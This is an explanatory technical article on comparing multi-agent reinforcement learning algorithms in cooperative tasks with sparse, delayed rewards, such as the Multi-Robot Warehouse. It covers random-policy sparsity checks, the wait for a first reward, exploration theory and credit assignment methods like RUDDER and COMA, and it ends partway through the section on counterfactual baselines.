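# Evaluating reinforcement learning on cooperative tasks with sparse, delayed rewards

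## Cooperative tasks in which reward comes only at the end

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning involves several decision-makers, which share a reward when the task is cooperative. Researchers mostly study these teams in simulators, such as warehouses where robots fetch shelves or video games where units fight a battle. Some tasks give no reward until the team has completed a long sequence of correct actions. Learning is then slow, and training the same algorithm twice can produce one team that does the job and another that never improves. Comparisons between algorithms on such tasks have to account for this variation.

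### The learning loop, for one agent and for a team

The agent is the decision-maker, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment changes in response and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy assigns a probability to every available action, given what the agent has observed. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a reset to a time limit or a terminal state, and the return is the total reward over that episode.

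Chance plays a part in most environments, so no policy can guarantee a high return. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual goal as a policy with the highest expected return. Most algorithms maximise a discounted version of it, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained warehouse robots with γ = 0.99, which discounts a reward of 1 that lies 100 steps ahead to about 0.37. They then scored the robots on the undiscounted return, which in the warehouse is the number of deliveries, so the results measured a slightly different quantity from the one the algorithm had maximised.

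The reward does not indicate which action would have been right, so the agent has to find out by exploring. If most actions earn zero reward, the agent's early rewards are all zero, and it has no basis for preferring one action over another.

The standard model of a cooperating team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar (2022), in *Effects of Spectral Normalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as the tuple {S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, γ}. S is the set of environment states, and U is the set of actions available to each agent. P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the actions of the whole team, and r is the reward, a single number that every agent receives. Z is the set of possible observations, and O is the rule that determines which observation each agent gets in a given state.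 The number of agents is n, and γ is the discount factor.

"Partially observable" means that an agent's observation leaves out some of the state, so its policy must rely on the history of its observations and actions. "Decentralised" means that each agent picks its own action without access to its teammates' observations. Learning is harder for a team than for a single agent partly because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Four agents with five actions each have 625 joint actions at every step. Credit assignment, the problem of working out which past actions, and whose, produced a reward, is also harder because the reward is shared, so an agent that did nothing useful receives the same reward as one that helped.

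### Sparse reward and delayed reward

A sparse reward is zero at almost every time step. A delayed reward arrives many steps after the actions that earned it. The two often come together, but either can occur alone.

Albrecht and colleagues give a small example in which rewards are delayed but not sparse. A Mars rover has to carry samples back to its base. It can take a steep slope straight there, with a 50% chance of a fatal fall, or a longer route past two sites. Reaching each site gives a reward of −1, and reaching the base gives +10. Every step has a non-zero reward, but the decisive choice on the longer route is the first one, which brings an immediate negative reward.

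A bandit problem can have sparse rewards without delay. Each episode is a single action, like one pull on one of many slot machines, and the reward follows immediately. If 999 out of 1,000 machines never pay, a player can go a long time without winning, but when a win comes, the player knows which pull produced it.

Christianos and colleagues used a task with sparse, delayed rewards, a variant of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which is a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. A team of marines gets 1 for a victory or −1 for a defeat at the last time step, and zero at every earlier step. The sparseness is a problem because the learner rarely comes across a victory. When it does, the delay makes it hard to work out which of many earlier actions to repeat.

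### One delivery in the Multi-Robot Warehouse

The Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE) also combines cooperation with sparse, delayed rewards, but the reward can come several times in an episode. Christianos and colleagues released it in 2020 as a grid model of real warehouses in which robots carry whole shelves to human workers and put them back. The simulator keeps a list of requested shelves, by default as many as there are robots, and an episode lasts 500 steps.

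Each robot observes only the 3 by 3 square of cells centred on it. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) list what the observation contains: the robot's own position, heading and load, whether it is standing on a path, and, for each of the nine cells, whether there is a robot, which way that robot faces, whether there is a shelf and whether that shelf is on the request list. This adds up to 71 numbers. A robot carrying nothing can't observe a requested shelf two cells away, so it has to search.

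The robot has five actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, load or unload, and stay put. *Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE)*, the simulator's documentation, lists four and leaves out staying put, though its code sample shows five. The robot cannot move sideways, so it rounds a corner by turning and then moving forward. While empty, it can drive under the shelves. Once it is under a requested shelf, it can load it, but it must then keep to the corridors because a loaded robot cannot pass under other shelves. When the robot brings the shelf to a goal cell at the bottom of the warehouse, the simulator gives a reward of 1 and replaces the request with a new one, drawn at random from the shelves not already requested.

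The robot is still carrying the shelf at this point, and it cannot pick up another until it puts this one down in an empty storage place, not in a corridor. Christianos and colleagues identify this return trip as a major part of the difficulty.

Suppose the requested shelf is five cells away with one turn on the way, and the goal is ten cells further on with two turns. The delivery then takes 19 actions, including loading, and the first 18 earn no reward. Returning the shelf adds about a dozen unrewarded steps before the robot can start again. A robot that is still learning takes much longer, since these counts assume it already knows the way.

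Robots in the warehouse earn reward only for delivering a requested shelf to the goal, not for finding it, loading it or returning it to storage. In the rules set out by *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), a shelf earns reward at the goal only if it is ready for delivery. A robot carrying a requested shelf one cell from the goal when time runs out gets the same return as one that has spun in place for 500 steps. There are no penalties, so blocking a corridor only wastes time.

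When two robots head for the same cell, the original simulator lets one of them through, but the reimplementation in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the episode. The original can reward only the robot that made the delivery, but a Dec-POMDP requires a shared reward, so experimenters add up the individual rewards and give every robot the sum, as *Coordination Matters* (2026) does.

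### Two kinds of cooperation

No step in that delivery required a second robot. Mehta and colleagues call RWARE a relatively simple environment because one agent can complete the task without help from the others. But Papoudakis and colleagues write that the tasks with four robots require extensive coordination, because robots can get stuck in the narrow passages, which rarely happens with two. The two descriptions are compatible if the first is about making a single delivery and the second is about reaching a high total. One robot can score alone, but four robots can come close to four times its score only if they keep out of each other's way and go after different shelves.

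Division of work also matters during training. Christianos and colleagues found that agents learning independently often improve at different rates. A robot that is early in learning to deliver can take all the requests, which leaves its slower teammates fewer chances to find a reward.

Level-Based Foraging (LBF) can require stricter cooperation. Agents and food items stand on a grid, each with a numerical level. An agent can move in four directions, stay put, or try to collect food next to it. Agents collect an item if the levels of those trying at the same time step add up to at least the item's level. Each of them then receives the food's level times its own level, divided by the product of the total level of all food in the episode and the combined level of the agents that took part. If agents of levels 1 and 2 together collect an item of level 3, and all the food on the grid adds up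 to 6, they get 1/6 and 1/3. With this scaling, a team that clears the grid has a combined return of 1. LBF also has a setting in which all agents always get the same reward. *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments*, an introduction by the simulators' makers, recommends this setting as a credit assignment problem.

In LBF's forced-cooperation tasks, every item's level is so high that all the agents have to stand next to it and collect it at the same time. An agent that tries to collect an item alone gets zero reward, the same as if it had walked away. Suppose that at each step, each agent has a 0.02 probability of being in place and trying to collect, independently of the others. The chance of a reward at that step is then 1 in 2,500 with two agents and 1 in 125,000 with three. Papoudakis and colleagues could not get any of their nine algorithms to learn the forced-cooperation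 variant with three or more agents.

A good result in RWARE shows that an algorithm can find a long chain of actions and keep the traffic moving. It is weak evidence that the algorithm will do well in LBF with forced cooperation, where several agents must act at the same moment.

In Overcooked, a video game that researchers have adapted as a test environment, agents play chefs who work together to fetch ingredients, use kitchen tools and serve dishes. Albrecht and colleagues describe one implementation in which agents by default receive a reward only when they complete a recipe, though experimenters can switch on extra rewards for progress towards it.

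### The algorithms under comparison

Independent learning trains each agent with a single-agent algorithm and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Independent Q-learning (IQL) estimates the return that follows each action and favours the action with the highest estimate. Independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO) adjusts the policy directly, in limited steps, towards actions that turned out better than a second network, the critic, had predicted. The weakness of this approach is that each agent's environment keeps changing as its teammates learn.

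A centralised critic is a second network that receives information about the whole team during training. In MAPPO, the multi-agent counterpart of IPPO, each policy still uses only its own agent's observations, and the team does not need the critic after training.

Value decomposition methods learn a value for the team's joint action and build it from per-agent values. VDN sums the per-agent values. QMIX combines them with another network, under the condition that the actions with the highest per-agent values together form the joint action with the highest value. QPLEX, a later method, keeps that condition and allows a wider range of combinations.

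The algorithms also differ in the data they can use. IPPO and MAPPO are on-policy, meaning they learn only from data gathered by the current policy, while IQL, VDN and QMIX are off-policy and also learn from stored older data. All three families are still used as baselines. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, compares its method with IPPO, IQL, MAPPO and a descendant of VDN on six benchmarks, including RWARE and LBF.

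To choose between two such algorithms, a researcher trains each of them several times on the same task. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that fixes the run's chance events, such as the initial network weights and the sampled actions. When rewards are sparse, those events can decide how soon the team finds its first reward, or whether it ever does, and runs of one algorithm may then differ by more than the two algorithms do. Albrecht and colleagues name sensitivity to seeds, and to settings chosen before training, as a main reason why algorithms are harder to compare here than in most of machine learning. More runs would help, but they take a lot of computing time. Papoudakis and colleagues used five seeds per task, and their experiments still took 138,916 CPU hours, not counting the search for good settings. The evaluator therefore has to infer from a small sample of runs whether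 one algorithm is better than the other on the task.

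## Measuring how rare the reward is before training

An evaluator can estimate how sparse a task's reward is before training by letting a team act at random for many episodes and counting how often it scores. The count gives an initial estimate of how long a learner will take to get its first reward and how much that time will vary between training runs.

### The random-policy check

A random policy gives every available action the same probability at every step. Papoudakis and colleagues provide a short script that plays one episode of RWARE with this policy. It creates and resets the warehouse, then draws a random action for each robot at every step until the episode ends. To measure how rare the reward is, the evaluator runs the script in a loop with the display off and adds up the rewards.

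The main number to record is p, the share of episodes that contain at least one reward. The mean return and the average number of steps per reward are also useful. When rewards are rare and scattered, p nearly equals the mean return because few episodes contain more than one reward, but the two differ when rewards come in bunches. A mean return of 0.05 could come from one reward in every twentieth episode or from twenty rewards in one episode out of 400, and the second task is much harder to start learning.

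The random team has to face the same task as the learners, with the same map, team size, time limit and number of requested shelves. RWARE has an "easy" setting with twice as many requests as robots and a "hard" setting with half as many. Christianos and colleagues warn that a robot is less likely to bring the right shelf by chance when there are few requests, especially on a large map. An estimate of p for one variant is therefore of little use for another.

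The precision of the estimate depends mostly on the number of rewarded episodes. With k rewarded episodes, the relative error is about 1/√k, so 100 of them give p to within about 10%. If p is 0.05, that takes 2,000 episodes, or a million steps. Christianos and colleagues needed 1 minute 41 seconds of processor time per 100,000 steps, including training, in the smallest two-robot warehouse, so a million random steps should take about a quarter of an hour. If none of N episodes contains a reward, p could still be as high as about 3/N at the 95% confidence level.

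### How long a run waits for its first reward

Suppose each episode contains a reward with probability p, independently of the others. The first reward comes in episode k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, since the k − 1 episodes before it must be empty. Let m be the mean number of episodes up to and including the first reward. At least one episode is needed, and with probability 1 − p it is empty and m more are needed on average. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p.

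If each episode independently has probability p of producing a reward, the probability of seeing no reward in N episodes is (1 − p)^N. The mean wait for the first reward is 1/p episodes, or 500/p steps if each episode lasts 500 steps. The standard deviation of the wait is √(1 − p)/p episodes, which for small p is almost as large as the mean.

| Chance of a reward per episode | Mean wait | One run in 20 waits longer than | Chance of no reward in 2 million steps |
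|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10,000 steps | 30,000 steps | practically zero |
| 0.001 | 500,000 steps | 1.5 million steps | 2% |
| 0.0001 | 5 million steps | 15 million steps | 67% |

This is why slow learning and wide variation between runs tend to occur together. If p is 0.05, some runs take three times as long as the average to find their first reward, but the delay is too short to notice in a training run of millions of steps. If p is 0.001, the same relative spread takes up a large part of the training budget. Of five runs with the same algorithm and settings, the luckiest finds its first reward after about 100,000 steps on average and the unluckiest after about 1.1 million. If an evaluator compared two algorithms at step 500,000, more than a third of the runs would not yet have found a reward to learn from.

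The derivation assumes that p stays fixed until the first reward, which is only roughly true of a learner. The learner's initial network weights make some actions more likely than others, and updates made on zero rewards can shift the policy further. As a result, p differs between seeds, which makes the wait for the first reward vary even more.

Sun and Shi (2026), in *LOD*, compared MAPPO with a modified version of it in warehouses with four robots, using five seeds. They report very large variation in RWARE and attribute it to the sparse rewards. Sparse rewards could cause this by making some runs wait longer than others for their first delivery, but the paper's curves show means and standard deviations, not how long each run waited.

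### Longer sequences and simultaneous actions

If a reward requires five particular choices in a row, and there are five actions to choose from each time, a random agent gets them all right with probability (1/5)⁵, or 1 in 3,125. Each further required choice divides the chance by five. If two agents must both complete such a sequence at the same time, the chance is 1 in 3,125², or about 1 in 9.8 million, the same as for one agent completing a sequence twice as long.

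The calculation is only valid if exactly one sequence works and the agents get one attempt per episode. Most benchmarks are less strict. If a robot in RWARE had to perform the exact 19 actions of the delivery described earlier, its chance of doing so at random would be 1 in 5¹⁹, or about 1 in 19 trillion. But it can take many different routes, undo a wrong turn, pick up any requested shelf and keep trying for 500 steps. Robots acting at random deliver about a trillion times as often as the exact-sequence figure implies, which is a good reason to measure p instead of calculating it from the rules.

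### A worked example from the warehouse

The estimate used in that comparison comes from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Warehouse Automation* (Allman, Thang and colleagues, 2025), a student report for an artificial intelligence course at Oral Roberts University. The students state that it is not a formal research publication. They report that a random policy had a mean return of 0.05 with two robots in the smallest warehouse and 0.02 with four robots in a larger one. They do not say how many episodes they used for either figure.

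Stronger evidence is indirect and comes from the smallest two-robot warehouse, where Papoudakis and colleagues report returns of 0.12 for VDN, 0.14 for QMIX and 0.28 for IQL. None of the three showed any learning. These are the highest returns reached during training, so they should be somewhat above those of random play. These results make 0.05 plausible as an order of magnitude, but an evaluator who wants to rely on the number should run the 2,000 episodes.

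If the team makes 0.05 deliveries per episode, it makes one every 20 episodes, or every 10,000 steps. This matters for algorithms such as IQL and QMIX, which usually explore with an ε-greedy rule. An agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. Training starts with ε near 1 and lowers it on a fixed schedule, which covers the first 50,000 steps in the default settings listed by Allman and colleagues.

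Fully random play would produce about five deliveries in 50,000 steps. The expected number is lower for the learner, because its actions are fully random only at the start. The size of the drop depends on how useful its untrained "best" actions are. In a pessimistic case, a delivery happens only if k actions in a row are all random. If ε falls linearly from 1 to 0, the expected number of deliveries is then 5/(k + 1), which is 0.25 for k = 19. The probability of no deliveries before exploration ends is below 1% when the expected number is five and 78% when it is 0.25.

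The students' tuned schedule lowers ε over 5 million steps, which raises the upper limit from 5 deliveries to 500. Their agents learned nothing in 2 million steps with the default settings, but QMIX reached a return of 3.25 after 20 million steps with the tuned ones. The students call the longer exploration critical, and the higher limit makes that plausible. However, they also increased the batch size, replay buffer and training length, so their results don't isolate the schedule's effect.

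IPPO and MAPPO have no such schedule. They sample actions from the policy itself, so they keep exploring as long as the policy remains random. Christianos and colleagues encouraged this in their own policy-based learners by adding a small bonus for randomness to the training objective.

### Why the first reward is only part of the problem

A team acting at random for 40 million steps in this warehouse would make about 4,000 deliveries. If a training run still scores near zero after that many steps, it is unlikely that the team never found the first reward. This could still happen if the policy settled early into a habit, such as turning on the spot, that produces fewer deliveries than random play.

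The value of p is also a property of the task, so it is the same for every algorithm. But in the experiments of Papoudakis and colleagues, IPPO reached 20.22 in the two-robot warehouse where QMIX reached 0.14. The gap must come from how long each algorithm keeps exploring and how it uses the rewards it finds.

The effect of finding the reward sooner is hard to separate from the effect of learning faster afterward. Christianos and colleagues let each robot learn from its teammates' experience as well as its own. In RWARE, teams of N robots then began to improve in roughly 1/N of the steps that independent learners needed. The waiting-time formula predicts the same ratio, because the shortest of N independent waits is on average 1/N of a single robot's wait, and with shared experience every robot can learn from the first delivery. But sharing also gives each robot N times as much data to learn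 from after that delivery, which could produce the same speed-up.

### Combination locks

Theorists call the extreme case a "combination lock". *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) describes a version in which an episode has H steps and the agent starts in a special state. At each of the first H/2 steps, one action keeps it there, and any other action sends it away for the rest of the episode. The agent can earn reward only if it is still in the special state in the second half. A Q-learning agent whose value estimates start at zero leaves them all at zero until it gets the whole sequence right. With A actions, the chance of this is at most A^(−H/2) per episode, so the number of episodes the agent needs grows exponentially with H.

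*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a similar lock to show why exploration that works on bandit problems can fail when a task requires a sequence of actions. On bandit problems, ε-greedy exploration is slower than the best methods but still gives a useful guarantee. In the lock, the agent has to guess every correct action in the same episode, so its losses compared with the best policy grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode (the horizon).

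The lock is hard only for agents that explore without direction. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* also analyses Q-learning with a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried in a given state. The bonus leads the agent back to the furthest point it has reached and then to an untried action there, so it can solve the lock one step at a time. The number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with the horizon, the number of states and the number of actions. However, the method keeps a count for every state-action pair, which is impractical when there are too many states to list, as in a warehouse full of robots and movable shelves.

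Few real benchmarks make every mistake irreversible. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) identifies structural properties of tasks that limit how much data Q-learning needs when it explores at random. One is the covering length, the number of random episodes needed for an even chance of trying every action in every state. It is enormous for a combination lock but modest for a small grid where every move can be undone. An agent can often learn to act well without trying everything, so a large covering length does not prove that a task is hard.

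### The complexity of planning for a team

Another theoretical result concerns teams in particular. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) studied the problem of deciding, given a complete description of a Dec-POMDP and a time limit, whether any set of policies, one per agent, has an expected total reward that reaches a given target. They proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, which makes it one of the hardest problems for which a computer could check a proposed answer in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time.

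The same question has a polynomial-time solution for a single agent that observes the full state. If that agent has only partial observations, the question is PSPACE-complete, which most theorists believe is easier than NEXP-complete. A single agent can summarise everything it has observed as a set of probabilities over the possible states, called a belief state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the greater difficulty for teams to the lack of a common belief state, since each agent has observed different things. If the agents shared all their observations through a communication channel, the team could plan as one agent.

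The proof by Bernstein and colleagues turns a tiling puzzle into a team task. The environment picks two positions on a huge grid and shows one to each agent. Without communicating, each agent names a tile for its position. The team gets 0 if the two tiles could belong to one valid tiling and −1 otherwise. It can guarantee a 0 only if a valid tiling of the whole grid exists, and deciding whether one exists is NEXP-complete.

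The theorem is about planning with a known model, so it leaves out exploration. It concerns exact solutions to the worst instances and does not depend on how sparse the reward is, so it cannot show whether RWARE is harder than LBF. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies classes of team problem whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to polynomial time. One of the properties it studies is whether agents' movements and observations affect each other. Warehouse robots can block each other, so they are not strictly independent in this sense, though two robots in separate aisles come close.

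### The effective horizon

Worst-case results describe combination locks well but don't fit ordinary benchmarks. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for a measure that would predict how much training a particular task needs. They listed every state of 155 single-agent tasks, including Atari games and grid worlds, and found that in about two-thirds of them an agent could act optimally by always picking the action that would have the highest expected return if all later actions were random.

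They built an algorithm on this observation. To choose the first action, it tries every sequence of k actions m times, following each with random play until the end of the episode. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average return, then chooses each later action the same way. For an episode of T steps with A actions, this takes T² × A^k × m steps, which equals T² × A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy.

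Three of the paper's examples separate sparse rewards from delayed ones. If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, as in a combination lock, the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. If every correct action immediately earns a reward of 1, the effective horizon is close to 1. It stays close to 1 if those same rewards all arrive at the end of the episode, because random play to the end still reveals which first action was better. Under this measure, delay alone does not make a task hard to explore, though it can still hinder algorithms that learn in other ways.

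Laidlaw and colleagues then trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, for 5 million steps on each task. The effective horizon's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of training PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula and 0.35 for the covering length. For DQN, the correlations were 0.74, 0.15 and 0.27. The effective horizon also predicted whether an algorithm would solve a task within the 5 million steps, with 86% accuracy for both algorithms.

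These tasks were deterministic, so the same action in the same state always had the same result. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made them unpredictable by adding a 25% chance at each step that the previous action would be repeated. They also replaced the original algorithm with one that uses neural networks to estimate the returns of random play. The new algorithm did as well as PPO and DQN in 85% of the tasks that both solved, and it never succeeded where both failed.

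This is good evidence that random play can be used to learn a lot about how hard a single-agent task will be, but the evidence is weaker for a warehouse team. Computing the effective horizon exactly requires a full table of states, and the original tasks had at most 200 steps and no teams. A team of four robots has far more joint actions, and no robot observes the whole state. The measure also does not account for generalisation, a network's ability to apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones.

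Two tasks with the same p can differ in how much a good first action improves the odds. If random play leads to a delivery in 5% of episodes after one first action and 4% after another, an evaluator needs about 3,400 episodes of each, or 3.4 million steps in all, before the difference is twice its standard error. To find where such differences lie, the evaluator can repeat the random-policy check from later starting points, for example with a robot already under a requested shelf, and then with one already carrying it. If p rises at each stage, random play gives a learner some indication of which actions help. If p stays flat until the robot is almost at the goal, random play gives little indication before then, much as in a combination lock.

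## Tracing a late reward back to the actions that earned it

When a team of warehouse robots makes its first delivery, the learning algorithm receives a single reward of 1 after a long run of zeros. The record of the episode contains every robot's actions, including the moves, turns and one load action that made the delivery possible and many others that made no difference. The algorithm has to divide the credit across time steps and robots. Both divisions are unreliable when rewards are few, which helps explain how a team can make thousands of deliveries by chance without learning how to make them.

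### How discounting weakens a late reward

Most algorithms credit an action at step t with the discounted return from that step, so a reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γ^k. With γ = 0.99, the first action of the 19-step delivery described earlier gets 0.83 of the reward. The share falls to 0.37 at a distance of 100 steps and to 0.007 at 500 steps, the length of a warehouse episode. If the only delivery comes at the end of the episode, the learner can hardly distinguish an opening move that led to it from one that did not.

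Raising γ to 0.999 lifts the last two figures to 0.90 and 0.61, but it also adds noise. Over 500 steps, the weights add up to 393 instead of 99, so an action's return includes about four times as much of what happens later, most of which has nothing to do with the action.

Discounting can also favour the wrong actions. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) describes it as a built-in assumption that actions close to a reward deserve a stronger learning signal, whatever their relevance. Suppose a robot loads a requested shelf, wanders about and reaches the goal 60 steps after loading. The load action gets 0.55 of the reward, while a pointless turn five steps before the goal gets 0.95. With enough data, the learner corrects this by finding that other actions in the same place led to returns just as high, but after one or two deliveries it has nothing to compare the turn with.

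### One-step updates and whole-episode returns

A one-step method such as Q-learning does not wait for the return. After each action, it moves its estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves. If every estimate starts at zero, the first delivery changes only the estimate for the last action, the move onto the goal cell. The estimate for the action before it changes on the next delivery by the same route, when that action leads to a state with a non-zero estimate. Each delivery extends credit back by one action, so the first of 19 actions gets none until the nineteenth delivery.

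Even then it gets very little credit. Without discounting, after k deliveries the estimate for the action d steps from the reward equals the probability of at least d heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. With α = 0.1 and d = 19, the estimate is about one ten-millionth after 50 deliveries and takes about 190 to reach half its final value. A random team that makes one delivery every 10,000 steps would need 1.9 million steps to make 190, and every delivery would have to follow the same route.

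Off-policy algorithms such as IQL and QMIX learn more from each delivery because they can update on stored steps repeatedly. But if one stored step in 10,000 carries a reward, only about one in 300 random batches of 32 steps includes a rewarded step.

Delay slows learning even more if the step size α shrinks during training. When the learner weights all past samples equally, α falls as 1/k, and the number of deliveries needed to credit an action d steps back grows roughly as e^d. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), a paper on learning from delayed rewards, proves that one-step methods can need a number of updates exponential in the delay to correct their initial error.

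Whole-episode (Monte Carlo) methods credit each action with the return that actually followed it, so a single delivery is enough to change the estimates for all 19 actions. However, the return also depends on everything that happened after the action, including the robot's later random choices, its teammates' behaviour and the shelves the simulator requested next.

The choice between one-step targets and whole-episode returns is a trade-off between bias and variance. A one-step target varies little from sample to sample because it depends on only one reward and one change of state. However, any error in the value estimate for the next state biases the target, and early in training on a sparse-reward task that estimate is zero for almost every state. A whole-episode return has no such bias but varies much more.

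The usual compromise is the n-step return, which adds up n actual rewards and uses an estimate for the rest:

r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(n−1) r_{t+n−1} + γⁿ V(s_{t+n})

V(s) is the estimated return from state s. Christianos and colleagues used n = 5 for their warehouse robots. Each delivery then passes credit five actions further back, so the first of 19 actions gets some credit on the fourth delivery. Other algorithms average the returns over many values of n, multiplying the weight by λ for each extra step. With λ = 0.9, the average n is ten. Comparing a one-step value method with a policy method that uses longer returns is therefore partly a comparison of n, and an evaluator should report n for each algorithm.

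### How noisy one batch is

On-policy algorithms estimate each policy update from a single batch of new episodes. If the team succeeds in 1% of episodes and a batch holds 100, the chance that a batch contains no success is 0.99^100, or 37%. Another 37% of batches contain exactly one success, 18% contain two, and 8% contain three or more.

The number of successes per batch has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.01 × 0.99), which is also about 1. The success rate estimated from one batch therefore has a relative error of about 100%. Cutting the error to 10% would take about 9,900 episodes, or nearly 5 million warehouse steps, per update.

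The effect on the policy is worse than you would expect from the error in the success rate. A basic policy-gradient method makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. A batch with no success therefore does not change the policy, while a batch with one success makes every action before the reward more likely. If a robot scores at step 400 and only 19 of its actions mattered, the method also reinforces the other 381.

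Over many successes these accidental changes average out, because only the useful actions recur. With one success per batch, most of the change is accidental, and it can push the policy towards behaviour that makes the next success less likely. IPPO and MAPPO limit the size of each change, which reduces the damage from one misleading batch but adds no information. The accidental changes differ between seeds, so runs can diverge even if they all find their first reward at the same time.

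### Experiments that vary the delay

Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed moving the reward closer to the actions that caused it. Their method, RUDDER, trains a recurrent neural network to predict the episode's final return from what has happened so far. The change in the prediction at each step becomes the reward for that step. Suppose the prediction for a warehouse robot starts at 0.1, jumps to 0.6 when the robot loads a requested shelf, and reaches 1 at the goal. The robot then receives a reward of 0.5 as soon as it loads the shelf.

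A correction at the end of the episode makes up for any prediction error, so the total reward and the best policies stay the same. In the ideal case, the expected future reward is zero after every step, and the learner can judge an action by averaging its immediate reward.

To test the method, Arjona-Medina and colleagues built small tasks with an adjustable delay. In Trace-Back, an agent moves on a grid. If it starts by going up and then right, it loses 50 at once and gains 150 at the end of the episode. Any other start gains 50 at once and nothing later. All later moves are random and have no effect on the return. In The Choice, the first action determines which of two branches the agent enters, and random events along the branch add to or subtract from a final reward. The table shows the mean number of episodes, over 100 trials, that each method needed to solve the task. The λ methods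 use λ = 0.9.

| Task | Delay in steps | λ method | Whole-episode returns | RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-Back | 6 | 8,682 | not tested | 996 |
| Trace-Back | 10 | 48,158 | not tested | 1,186 |
| Trace-Back | 20 | 273,061 | not tested | 1,049 |
| Trace-Back | 25 | 454,031 | not tested | 1,237 |
| The Choice | 10 | 66,141 | 10,921 | 3,520 |
| The Choice | 35 | 383,422 | 50,464 | 3,850 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly changes with the delay in either task. The growth in the λ method's learning time on Trace-Back is harder to interpret because the experimenters enlarged the grid for longer delays, which also gave the learner more states to learn about. They left out whole-episode returns on Trace-Back, noting that these would solve the task very fast. The λ method's times also grow more slowly than exponentially, although the experimenters describe RUDDER's advantage as exponential.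 The times rise 5.7-fold between delays of 10 and 20 steps. At a steady exponential rate, they would rise another 2.4-fold by 25 steps, but the measured increase is 1.7-fold.

The Choice is meant to show the weakness of whole-episode returns, since much of the final reward comes from random events. Yet learning from these returns took only about a sixth to an eighth as many episodes as the λ method. The figures come from a table in the appendix's section on The Choice, but the table's caption names a different task.

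The advantage was smaller in ordinary games. In tests on 52 Atari games, with three seeds each, PPO learned faster with RUDDER on 32 and reached higher final scores on 29. Arjona-Medina and colleagues report larger gains on four games they chose for their delayed rewards. They also warn that the prediction network has trouble with very long sequences and can introduce spurious rewards.

RUDDER needs some successful episodes to start with. Its network learns which events matter by comparing episodes that had different returns. If every episode so far has returned zero, the network predicts zero at every step and there is no reward to redistribute.

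### Teammates as a source of noise

A shared reward adds a second credit problem. Suppose N robots work independently, and the number of deliveries each one makes in an episode has variance σ². If each robot is rewarded for the team's total, its reward has variance Nσ². Its own actions affect that total no more than they affect its own count, so it needs N times as many episodes to detect their effect equally well.

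Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, prove a more general result with the same dependence on team size. They compare two ways of estimating how one agent should change its policy. One uses a critic that values the joint action of the whole team, and the other uses a critic that values only the agent's own action, averaged over what its teammates might do. The joint critic adds variance of at most

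(n − 1)(εB)² / (1 − γ²)

Here, n is the number of agents, and ε is the largest amount by which any one agent's action can be better or worse than its average action, given what the others do. B is the largest gradient of the log-probability the agent's policy assigns to an action. Going from two agents to four triples the bound, and going from two to eight multiplies it by seven. This is an upper limit, and the proof assumes both critics are exact, so the variance in an actual experiment may grow more slowly.

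Giving each robot its own reward would remove much of this noise, but a shared reward does not always prevent learning. Christianos and colleagues normally trained their independent learners on individual rewards. When they switched to the team's total reward in the easiest warehouse, the robots still learned.

### Counterfactual baselines

One way to isolate an agent's contribution is to compare the team's reward with what the team would have received without that agent. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this a difference reward and presents it as the origin of COMA, the method introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017). COMA estimates what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, rather than if it had been absent.

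COMA trains a critic to estimate Q(s, a), the return after the team takes joint action a in state s. For each agent i, it then subtracts a baseline, which is the average of Q over the actions that agent i could have taken, weighted by its policy, with the teammates' actions held fixed:

A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(a′_i) Q(s, (a_−i, a′_i))

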